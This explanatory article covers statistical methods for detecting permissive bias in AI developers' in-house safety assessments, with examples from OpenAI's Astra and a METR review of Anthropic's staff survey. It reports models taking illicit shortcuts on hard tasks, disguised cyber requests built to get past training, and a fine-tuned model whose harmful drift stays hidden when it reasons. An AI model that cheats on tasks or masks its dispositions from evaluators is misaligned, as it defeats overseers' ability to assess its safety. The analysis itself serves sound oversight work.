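# Detecting directional bias in AI developers' own safety assessments

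## What an in-house safety assessment is compared with

The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release. Usually their own staff run the tests and interpret the results. Their finding, which may be a score, an estimate or a verdict in words, is an *in-house assessment*. The company compares it with a level of danger set out in its own safety policy, and uses the comparison to help decide whether to release the model to the public and with what protections.

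The company that assesses a model's safety also makes money from releasing it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. But to show that in-house assessments do lean towards release, one needs something to compare them with, and the level in the policy is the wrong comparison.

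### How a developer reaches a release decision

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea of written safety policies for frontier models in 2023, and twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. Most of the policies name a few ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe (help with a biological weapon, attacks on computer systems, the automation of AI research) and describe how capable a model would have to be in each area before the developer must strengthen its protections.

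The evidence comes from tests and a good deal of judgement. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended server. Alignment tests examine what it tends to do, such as whether it follows its instructions, lies, or cheats when a task is too hard. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle in which the developer tests, makes fixes, tests again and then decides.

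OpenAI went through this cycle in the summer of 2026 with a model named Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. The company promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and for a Critical model the requirement also applies during development. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help.

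According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Staff worried that the training data might have contained the answers (contamination), so they built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again far outdid its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in doing so. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

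To test alignment, the staff gave both models extremely hard tasks with a tempting but illicit way out. In a simulated environment without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol took it in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of forbidden cyber requests that attackers had disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for the older model. OpenAI judged that the safeguards were now sufficient and went ahead, but limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

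The model was therefore released even though it crossed the policy's highest threshold, which delayed the release and set conditions on it. The verdict also depended on judgment, because "many" and "sufficiently" have no set figures and people must decide what amounts they mean. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership makes the final decision. These rules are changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported a rewrite of the framework in August. By November, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

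Policies differ in how much must stop when a model reaches a threshold. METR found that all twelve policies describe safeguards for deployed models, but only nine include conditions for halting deployment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved from promising to halt towards relying on safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment if the right safeguards weren't ready in time. A substantially different version replaced that policy in February 2026. The July 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires filters on dangerous requests, access controls and protection against theft for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic still promises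 a delay, but only if it has, or is about to have, a much more capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow.

Anthropic also makes the final judgement internally. Its subject experts assess the risks and draft a report every three to six months, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument partly on the company's alignment tests. It describes individual dangers as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely" and gives no single overall score.

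### A score of 42 and a threshold of 50

Because real assessments are this untidy, an invented example is better for defining the terms. In this example, a developer's staff give a new model a danger score of 42 out of 100. The company's policy sets a *release threshold* of 50, which is the level of measured danger the company uses to decide whether to release a model or which safeguards the model must have. Since 42 is below the threshold, the company releases the model with the ordinary safeguards.

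Somebody else then measures the same danger in the same model and gets 47. This second reading is a *reference measurement*, which may come from an independent assessor or from later events. The *paired difference* is the in-house reading minus the reference, here 42 − 47 = −5. The minus sign means that the developer erred in the *permissive direction*, the one that favours release. A permissive error is a reading that is too low on a danger scale or too high on a safety scale. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% is a reading on a safety scale. If an outside tester had sent the same requests and measured a refusal rate of 85% (a made-up figure), the paired difference would be +6.5 points, which is also in the permissive direction.

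A single difference of −5 is weak evidence of bias, because any two measurements disagree somewhat. *Directional bias* is a tendency for paired differences to fall on one side of zero more often than chance would explain. A sign test checks for it by comparing the numbers of positive and negative differences with what fair coin tosses would produce. *Drift* is a change in that bias over time. A developer whose results are always five points low has bias but no drift. If its results were two points low last year and are nine points low now, it has both.

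The person who takes the reference reading can also be swayed. *Blinding* means keeping from an assessor the facts that could do this, such as the threshold, the first reading or whose model it is. A blind assessor wouldn't know that the developer's reading was 42 or that the threshold was 50. *Independence* means that the assessor doesn't rely on the developer for selection, pay, access or permission to publish. An assessor can be largely independent without being blind, or the reverse. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came from an organisation that says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but the reviewers knew Anthropic's verdict while they worked.

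Outside assessments are often only partly independent. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of those that draw on non-public information. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had agreed on five business days with Astra but got four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 or more are often necessary. A rushed outside evaluator may bring out less of what a model can do than the developer's own team did, and report 38 where the team reported 42. The paired difference is then +4, and the developer looks cautious only because the reference was poor.

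### Three gaps, and the one that measures bias

People who argue about developers' results tend to confuse three differences. The first is score minus threshold (42 − 50 = −8), which is the margin by which the model passed. The second is score minus reference (42 − 47 = −5), which is the paired difference. The third is the change in either of these from one model to the next. Only the paired difference measures bias, and the four invented models below show why. The two cases have the same in-house scores and differ only in the reference readings.

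| Model | In-house score | Score minus threshold (50) | Reference, case 1 | Score minus reference, case 1 | Reference, case 2 | Score minus reference, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | −20 | 31 | −1 | 32 | −2 |
| B | 36 | −14 | 35 | +1 | 40 | −4 |
| C | 42 | −8 | 41 | +1 | 47 | −5 |
| D | 45 | −5 | 46 | −1 | 54 | −9 |

In both cases, all four models pass and the margin shrinks each time, so someone who sees only the scores and the threshold can't tell the cases apart. In case 1, the models really are below the threshold and getting closer to it, and the paired differences scatter around zero. In case 2, all four differences are permissive and growing, and model D has crossed the threshold without the developer noticing.

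The change in the margin is no better as evidence, because the margin changes when models improve, when tests improve, and when the company changes its thresholds. The August Anthropic report, for example, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put the distinction in mathematical form. Write $y_t$ for the true danger of a model at time $t$ and $\hat{y}$ for the estimate that the tests yield. Then

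$$\text{Bias} = E[\hat{y} \mid y_t] - y_t$$

that is, the average estimate minus the truth. The threshold $y^*$ doesn't appear. It enters only in a separate quantity, the probability that the estimate reaches $y^*$, which says how likely the tests are to catch a model that has crossed.

Nobody observes $y_t$, so a reference measurement is used in its place, and that measurement has its own errors. Paired differences can reveal only error that the two assessors don't share. If the developer and the outsider use the same weak test and both score ten points too low, their paired difference is zero, but the bias is still ten points.

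A row of passing scores may also mean little if the developer released only the models that passed. OpenAI held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, so a list of OpenAI's released models leaves out at least one model that had not yet met them.

This sort of selection can also distort the paired differences. Suppose several models each have a true danger score of exactly 50, and a test scores each one 45 or 55 with equal probability. If the developer releases only the models that scored 45, every released model will show a difference of −5 from an accurate reference, even though the test is unbiased. Avoiding this error requires reference scores for the unreleased models too.

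### How a lean can arise without dishonesty

Staff know that delay is expensive, and this can bias an assessment toward permissiveness without anyone cheating. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week postponement substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic itself writes that its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Such an incentive can influence judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous enough that a sincere person could reach either conclusion.

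Expectations affect people's judgment even when they have nothing to gain. A team that scored the last model at 40 and expects a modest improvement will find a score of 42 easier to believe than 60. Psychologists call this influence of a number already in mind "anchoring".

*Selective follow-up* means re-examining only the results that point one way. In the earlier example, a model's true danger is 50 and a test reads 45 or 55 with equal chance. Suppose the staff accept a 45, but think a 55 looks like a mistake, so they rerun the test and report the second reading. They will report 45 three times out of four, and the average report will fall to 47.5, although the staff falsified nothing. Each re-check may be sensible on its own. OpenAI, for example, had good reason to wonder about contamination after a perfect score, and its fresh test confirmed the alarming result. But low scores can also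 be wrong, and staff seldom treat them with the same suspicion.

When a low score is wrong, the cause is often weak *elicitation*, which is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do through better instructions, better tools or more attempts. METR found that seven of the twelve policies state an intention to elicit full capabilities. Bova and colleagues model the estimate as the highest level of danger that any test has demonstrated, so it can fall below the true level but never exceed it. The size of the shortfall depends on how sensitive the tests are. With a constant sensitivity of 0.2 per point of danger, chosen here for illustration, their formula gives an average shortfall of five points, and an AI model whose true danger is 55 scores 50 or above only about 63% of the time. Real tests can also overestimate danger, for example through contamination, but assuming that they don't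 is reasonable where the main worry is ability that the testers failed to bring out.

The last source of bias is the freedom to choose among analyses. Suppose a model scores 42 with one attempt per task, 48 with ten attempts, and 53 with credit for partial successes. All three methods are defensible, so a team that chooses one after seeing the scores can settle on 42 in good faith. Anthropic acknowledges that its policy leaves "flexibility in how risk thresholds are evaluated", and adds that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment is.

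A developer's assessments can also be biased toward caution. In August 2026, weeks before its final verdict on Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A company that treats doubtful cases as dangerous will sometimes write 50 where a good reference has 47, a paired difference of +3. It might do this for cyberattacks but lean the other way on biology, and someone who pooled the two sets of differences could miss both biases. OpenAI's early warning about Astra agreed with its September verdict, but since both came from OpenAI, their agreement can't show whether either was biased.

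## What a paired sign test can and cannot show

Showing that a developer's assessments are biased in one direction requires comparing them with outside assessments of the same models across a series of pairs. The table shows invented data for twelve releases. The developer's staff and an independent assessor separately gave each model a danger score out of 100, and the release threshold was 50 throughout.

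| Release | In-house score | Independent score | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 28 | −6 |
| 2 | 25 | 28 | −3 |
| 3 | 27 | 24.5 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 30 | 34 | −4 |
| 5 | 29 | 37 | −8 |
| 6 | 33 | 34 | −1 |
| 7 | 36 | 41 | −5 |
| 8 | 38 | 36.5 | +1.5 |
| 9 | 37 | 44 | −7 |
| 10 | 41 | 43 | −2 |
| 11 | 43 | 52 | −9 |
| 12 | 45 | 55 | −10 |

Ten of the twelve differences are negative, meaning the developer rated the model as less dangerous than the independent assessor did, and the average difference is −4.25 points. The independent assessor scored the last two models above the threshold, but the developer released them because its own scores were below it.

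Pairing matters because the models differ so much from one another. Comparing only the two column averages (33.8 and 38.1) would leave that spread in the estimate. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be about 3.4 points, so a gap of 4.25 could easily be luck. Subtracting model by model removes most of the spread and cuts the standard error to about 1.2. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also recommends pairing when comparing two AI models on one set of questions. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calls the gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra data.

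### Ten minus signs out of twelve

The sign test uses only the sign of each difference. Its null hypothesis (the assumption under test) is that each difference $d$ is as likely to be negative as positive, whatever the signs of the others:

$$P(d<0)=P(d>0)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

If this is true, plus signs turn up like heads in a series of fair coin tosses. The probability of exactly $k$ plus signs among $n$ differences is

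$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things out of $n$. Twelve signs can fall in $2^{12}=4096$ equally likely ways. One of these has no plus signs, 12 have one and 66 have two. The probability of two or fewer is therefore

$$p=\frac{1+12+66}{4096}=\frac{79}{4096}\approx 0.019$$

So a developer with no lean would produce a list at least this permissive about 2% of the time. This 2% is the p-value, and by convention a p-value below 5% counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. The probability that the developer is unbiased is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible bias was before the test.

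The p-value doesn't measure the size of the lean either. The median (middle) difference in the table is −4.5. The same coin-toss arithmetic gives a 96% confidence interval for the true median from the third-lowest difference to the third-highest, or −8 to −1, so the lean could be serious or trivial. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the evalstats software package, emphasises intervals of this kind over p-values.

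The one-sided figure of 0.019 counts only lists that lean towards release. A one-sided test is fair if the analyst chose the direction before seeing any data and would treat even a strong lean towards caution as a null result. Choosing the side with more signs after seeing the data can double the rate of false alarms, from 5% to 10%. The two-sided test counts both extremes and gives 158/4096, or 0.039. Developers sometimes err towards caution, so the two-sided test is the safer default unless the analyst wrote down the one-sided question in advance.

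When both assessors give the same score, the standard procedure is to drop the pair. *Lesson 20* of a Penn State statistics course does this in an example where doctors measured ten patients' blood pressure before and after surgery. One patient's pressure didn't change and eight of the other nine patients' fell, so the test uses nine pairs and gives p = 0.0195. Dropping a few ties does little harm, but dropping many can make the result misleading. If two assessors agreed exactly on 100 models and split ten to two on another twelve, the p-value would still be 0.019, even though they nearly always agreed. A stricter method counts each tie as a cautious difference. Adding one tie to the invented series would then raise the p-value to 0.046, and adding two would raise it to 0.090.

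A low p-value also doesn't identify the cause of a difference. In the early eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found that male births in London had outnumbered female births in each of 82 years. He showed that chance could hardly explain this and credited divine providence, but his calculation, though sound, didn't favor that explanation over other causes. Ten minus signs could likewise mean that the developer scores too low or that the independent assessor scores too high. The test treats the two columns alike, so only outside evidence about the assessor's accuracy can show which one is wrong.

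### Using the sizes of the differences

Differences of −1 and −10 count the same in a sign test. The signed-rank test, developed by Frank Wilcoxon in 1945, partly accounts for their size. The analyst ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive ones. In the invented series, +1.5 has rank 2 and +2.5 has rank 4, so the positive ranks sum to 6.

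Under the null hypothesis, each of the twelve ranks is equally likely to be positive or negative, which again gives 4096 possibilities. In 14 of them, the positive ranks sum to 6 or less (no positive ranks at all, rank 1 alone, ranks 1 and 2, and so on). The one-sided p-value is therefore 14/4096, or 0.003. It is lower than the sign test's because the developer's two cautious errors were among its smallest.

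This extra sensitivity depends on the assumption, as Penn State explains, that the distribution is symmetric, so if the developer has no lean, an error of −8 must be as likely as one of +8. Danger scores could easily violate this assumption, because a developer might usually score a point or two above the reference but occasionally fail to bring out a major ability and score far below it. Suppose that, of twenty differences, ten are small and positive and ten are large and negative. The sign test shows no imbalance, while the signed-rank test gives a p-value of about 0.03. The large misses matter for safety, but they are not directional bias, which here means a tendency to fall on one side more often.

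### Looking for drift

A developer's bias can also change over time. The Cox-Stuart test checks for this by applying the sign test again. According to R Documentation's *Cox Stuart Trend Test*, the test splits a time-ordered series into two halves and compares each value in the first half with the value in the same position in the second. If the series has an odd number of values, the test leaves out the middle one.

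The invented series gives six comparisons:

| Earlier difference | Later difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −5 | less permissive |
| −3 | +1.5 | less permissive |
| +2.5 | −7 | more permissive |
| −4 | −2 | less permissive |
| −8 | −9 | more permissive |
| −1 | −10 | more permissive |

Three of the six moved in the permissive direction, which is the average result for six tosses of a fair coin. The series therefore contains evidence of bias but not of drift.

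That is weaker than evidence of a constant bias. With six comparisons, the result falls below the 5% level only if all six go the same way, since five out of six gives a one-sided p-value of 7/64, or 0.11. *Section 3.4 and 3.5 examples* includes a classroom exercise that applies the test to average global temperatures over thirteen decades, and all six later decades are warmer than their earlier partners (p = 1/64). But if a developer's bias were growing so that each comparison had a 75% chance of moving the permissive way, all six would do so only 18% of the time. In the invented series, the average difference went from −3.25 in the first half to −5.25 in the second, but twelve releases are too few to tell whether that change is real.

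The test must use the paired differences. The in-house scores alone also give six rises out of six, but those rises show only that the developer's later models scored as more dangerous.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

Many assessments end in a verdict, such as "below the threshold", rather than a score, so there is no numerical difference between assessors to calculate. McNemar's test (1947) can be used instead. It excludes the models on which both assessors agree and counts the disagreements in each direction. If neither assessor is more inclined than the other to call models safe, "developer says safe, outsider says dangerous" should be as common as the reverse, and the same formula as the sign test applies.

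Suppose a developer and an outsider give verdicts on thirty models and disagree about nine, and the developer's verdict is more permissive in eight of the nine. The one-sided p-value is (1 + 9)/512, or 0.020. By contrast, the code in *Section 3.4 and 3.5 examples* tests 20 disagreements that split 8 to 12, giving a two-sided p-value of 0.50.

Verdicts carry less information than scores. In the series of twelve releases, the assessors disagree about the verdict only for the last two. Both disagreements are in the permissive direction, but a sign test on two pairs gives a p-value of 1/4, compared with 0.019 for the underlying scores.

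Looking only at released models distorts verdicts even more than scores. If every model in the sample passed the developer's own assessment, the developer can only disagree by being more permissive, so McNemar's test will find a permissive lean in any developer with enough disagreements.

### Testing the scores against the threshold

All twelve in-house scores are below the threshold of 50. A sign test on the scores minus the threshold would give twelve negative signs and a p-value of 1/4096, or 0.0002. This does not test for bias, even though the p-value is much smaller than the 0.019 from the paired differences.

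The calculation doesn't use the independent scores at all. What it rejects is the idea that the developer's models typically score 50, which nobody had proposed. The arithmetic itself is legitimate when the fixed number is what the analyst wants to know about. Penn State uses it to ask whether doctors with many patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, spend less than 22 minutes on a typical visit. (A heap of scores just under the limit would be more suspicious, as with pollution readings in the Indian state of Gujarat, but finding one takes a different test.)

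### How many releases are enough

A sign test can miss a real lean. Its power is the probability that it will detect a lean of a given size. This table gives the power of a one-sided test at the 5% level if three in four differences truly fall on the permissive side.

| Paired differences | Minus signs needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 24% |
| 12 | 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 15 | 62% |
| 23 | 16 | 80% |

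With twelve releases, the test would miss this substantial lean more than half the time. Its power would be only 8% for a milder lean, where 60% of differences are permissive. A developer that publishes twelve pairs and reports "no significant bias" has therefore shown very little. Reaching 80% power for the larger lean takes 23 releases, and by then the staff and methods may have changed so much that a single figure for the developer's bias is no longer meaningful.

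A one-sided test needs at least five pairs to reach significance at the 0.05 level, because four minus signs out of four give a p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625. A two-sided test needs six, which matches the limit given in StatsRef's *sign tests*. At these minimums, every sign has to agree. The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the twelve-release series.

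### Why 200 tasks are not 200 pairs

Counting signs across tasks doesn't make up for the shortage of releases, because signs from the same assessment aren't independent. A frontier model may face hundreds of tasks in a single assessment, so an analyst could compare the developer's and the outsider's results on each of 200 tasks and count 200 signs. But if the developer's staff gave the model a poor set of tools, it will do worse on most of the tasks, and that one mistake will produce many minus signs.

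Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction for this to safety tests. If $n$ results fall into groups of average size $m$, and results in the same group have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. A correlation of 0 means that one result is no guide to the others in its group, and a correlation of 1 means that they all agree. For 200 tasks on one model with a correlation of only 0.1, the formula gives 200/20.9, or about 10. Extra tasks hardly help: 2,000 of them would still count as about 10, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$ for a single model. An analyst who treated the 200 signs as independent would raise a false alarm roughly 36% of the time, instead of 5%.

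The correlation is also hard to know, and an analyst with only one model can't estimate how much the bias varies between models. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) applies the same formula to 600 segments of brain recordings in groups of 20, which count as about 48 independent segments if the correlation is 0.6. Because the true correlation is seldom known precisely, the paper recommends judging sample size mainly by the number of groups.

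Treating related results as independent can make the standard error about three times too small. On DROP, a test that asks AI models several questions about each reading passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping of questions by passage, compared with 0.44 without it. Repeated attempts at one task cause the same problem. In an example from *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), an AI agent makes 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks makes the standard error about 2.9 times too small.

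Published safety results often leave out what a reader would need to make the correction. Kaur looked at nine public documents about frontier models and found that none reported how far the results depended on one another. In one of them, Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2, four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the staff sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. Kaur also points out that a hundred attacks by one expert amount to a single trial if the expert adapts each attack to the last.

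The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compares models on fifteen tasks with five attempts each. It computes one success rate per task and runs Wilcoxon's test on those rates, which suits a claim about how models handle tasks. A claim about how a developer assesses its models needs one difference per model. The simplest way to get one is to average the 200 task differences for each model and count the sign of the average.

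The analyst can also run a permutation test by flipping the signs of all the differences for a model together, trying every combination of flips across the models, and counting how often the overall average is at least as permissive as the observed one. For the twelve invented releases, this happens in 13 of 4096 combinations (p = 0.003). Like Wilcoxon's test, the permutation test assumes symmetry. For larger sets of results, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends statistical models that separate the sources of variation and estimate how hard each item is.

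Even whole releases may not be independent. Suppose the twelve releases belong to four families of three, and each family shares a base model and a set of tests. The average difference is negative in all four families, but a sign test on four families then gives a one-sided p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06. That misses the 5% level, although the same scores gave 0.019 when each release was counted separately.

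### Testing again after every release

Rerunning the test after each release and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. In the invented series, the one-sided p-value is 0.063 after seven releases, 0.145 after eight and 0.055 after ten, and it first drops below 0.05 at the eleventh. For a developer with no directional bias, a single test after twelve releases gives a false alarm 1.9% of the time. Testing after every release up to the twelfth gives one 6.3% of the time, and this rate grows as the series continues.

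Frequent checks make the problem much worse. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports a simulation of six equally good models in which an analyst checks the ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly found a difference between the models in 30% to 51% of runs. A test designed for continuous checking did so in 1.6% of runs.

Such a test can work like a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes half of the current total on the next sign being negative, at even odds. The total grows by half with each minus sign and halves with each plus. If the signs are fair coin tosses, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of *ever* reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check after every release and claim evidence of bias as soon as the total reaches $20, though being able to check at any time reduces the test's power somewhat. After the twelve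 invented releases the total would be $14.42, below the threshold, but a thirteenth minus sign would raise it to $21.62.

Another approach is to use Bayesian methods, which update a probability as data come in. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that Bayesian conclusions stay valid whatever rule the analyst used to stop. But it warns that changing the model during testing, or choosing items based on earlier results, may undermine the decision to stop. This warning is quite relevant to a developer's releases, because they come in a fixed order and the developer's methods may well change between them.

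Choosing among tests creates the same danger. The invented series gives p-values of 0.019, 0.039 and 0.003, depending on the method, and an analyst who wanted a strong result could pick the last. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators report which analyses they planned in advance and how they dealt with multiple comparisons and optional stopping.

### Errors that both readings share

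No number of pairs will reveal a mistake that both assessors make. Write $T$ for a model's true danger, $s$ for an error that both share, $a$ for the developer's own error and $b$ for the outsider's. Leaving out random noise, the paired difference is

$$(T+s+a)-(T+s+b)=a-b$$

The shared error disappears along with the truth.

This cancellation is useful for some purposes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures whether a model's behaviour has changed after further training by having an AI judge rate its answers before and after. If the judge is too lenient by the same amount both times, the leniency cancels out and doesn't affect the measured change. But that leniency is part of what someone needs to detect when checking whether safety scores are too generous.

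Kaplan's results show how two careful assessors could easily make the same error. He trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it looked no worse than a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A developer and an outsider who both tested it with reasoning on would have agreed with each other and missed the change. The experiment deliberately retrained two small models, so it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial products.

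Detecting an error that the developer and the outsider share requires a case with a known answer. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous ability, so that testers can measure how often their method detects it. If the developer and the outsider both miss it half the time, their agreement about a new model is much weaker evidence. Later events can also provide a known answer. For example, a bank can compare its actual losses with its risk model's predictions to see whether the model was too optimistic.

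Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two independent samples of the same unchanged model and should find no difference. An outside assessor could do the same by scoring each model twice. This would show how much of a paired difference might be noise, but a constant error in the assessor's method would cancel out and go undetected.

### Has anyone published such a series?

No AI developer appears to have published a series of in-house danger scores alongside independent scores for the same models. Independent evaluations are scarce even for ordinary performance. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and finds that only eight include any third-party evaluation.

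*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), an outside study, offers the closest available comparison. It matches scores that developers reported for their own models with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks with its own software. The strictest match covers 824 of the company's scores on thirteen benchmarks. An analyst could subtract one set from the other, but the test settings may differ, and many of the scores share a model or a benchmark. The benchmarks also measure general performance rather than safety, and a high performance score helps to sell a model.

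*One prompt is not enough* (2026) gives some evidence that developers' reported scores lean high. It studies embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Their scores depend on the wording of the instructions, so the paper compares each developer's reported score with the range that different wordings produce. Most models' reported scores were above the median. This doesn't show that the developers meant to mislead anyone, since they may have reported scores from the wording that worked best during development.

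This is not evidence that danger scores are too low, because a developer that always looks for the instructions that bring out a model's best performance will get high scores on danger tests too. High scores on those tests count against release, so the habit would make the developer's safety assessments more cautious. Its assessments would lean permissive only if staff searched less hard when the ability is dangerous, and only paired scores on danger tests could show whether they do.

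## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and an outside assessor, METR, both assessed how far Anthropic's own models had taken over or sped up AI research. Anthropic counts this as a danger because models that help build better models could produce risky abilities before anyone has safeguards for them. METR examined Anthropic's answers in a May 2026 review and in two more documents in November. Between May and November, Anthropic changed its threshold and its models improved a great deal, so the assessments should be compared with care.

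### Sixteen staff and an entry-level job

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, most of its automated tests of research ability were no longer informative because its models already scored near the maximum, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

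Eleven people chose that answer and five chose another. Anthropic followed up only with those five, by direct message. Four settled on "unlikely", and the fifth never answered the question directly. In its February risk report, Anthropic nonetheless wrote that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

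Anthropic's explanation was that these people had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had lowered their view of the model's abilities on reflection. The company told METR that the fifth person "was clearly answering something different". It also warned that such assessments would become much more ambiguous.

The explanation is plausible, because the question combines a job grade, a deadline and a condition about tools, which makes it easy to misread. But someone who ticked "unlikely" may also have misread it, by picturing a harder threshold than Anthropic meant, such as replacing a senior researcher. Anthropic didn't ask any of the eleven what they had in mind.

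### METR's objections

METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood in April and one that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It graded an objection "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion, "significant" if it added real uncertainty, and "critical" if it was likely to overturn the conclusion. It found nothing critical. The table lists the objections to the survey and the direction each flaw could have moved the result.

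| Flaw | METR's grade | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Hides the level of risk |
| Staff may misjudge what AI does for their work | Significant | Either direction |
| The report counted a missing reply as a "no" | Significant | Permissive |
| Only the five worrying answers led to a follow-up | Minor | Permissive |
| The title and wording suggested the expected answer | Minor | Permissive |
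| The report left out the word "modest" | Minor | Permissive |
| Only 16 people replied | Minor | Adds noise |

The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening line told staff that it was meant to rule in or out AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), the stricter tier. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR saw nothing improper in stating the purpose, but thought the title and opening line could make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled ASL-4 out. It added that the table's label "might anchor" staff towards understating what the model could do.

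The coarse answer scale matters more than the wording. The survey result would look the same whether all 15 people who ended on "unlikely" put the chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months at 1% or at 45%. A 1% chance would be reassuring, but 45% would hardly support a verdict of "very low". METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

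The miscounted reply was a reporting error. METR wrote that an accurate summary would have said that one participant didn't directly answer and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR rated the error as significant in its first version but dropped it from the second because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It did the same with the omission of "modest", which had made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was.

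METR also objected to the argument built on the survey. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for dangerous research in every field, but didn't explicitly argue that AI research would be automated first. Ruling out full automation also doesn't rule out a dangerous speed-up. Progress could still become much faster if models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

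Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. If METR had seen only Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. The matching verdicts in the February case don't show that the survey was unbiased, because even a heavily biased survey can leave the verdict unchanged when the true danger is far below the threshold.

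### Counting the revisions

The result of a sign test on the revisions depends on how one missing reply is counted. Four people changed their answers, all in the permissive direction, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0625 and misses the 5% level. Counting the fifth person, who did not reply, as another "no", as Anthropic's report did, lowers the p-value to $(1/2)^5$, or 0.031, which is significant.

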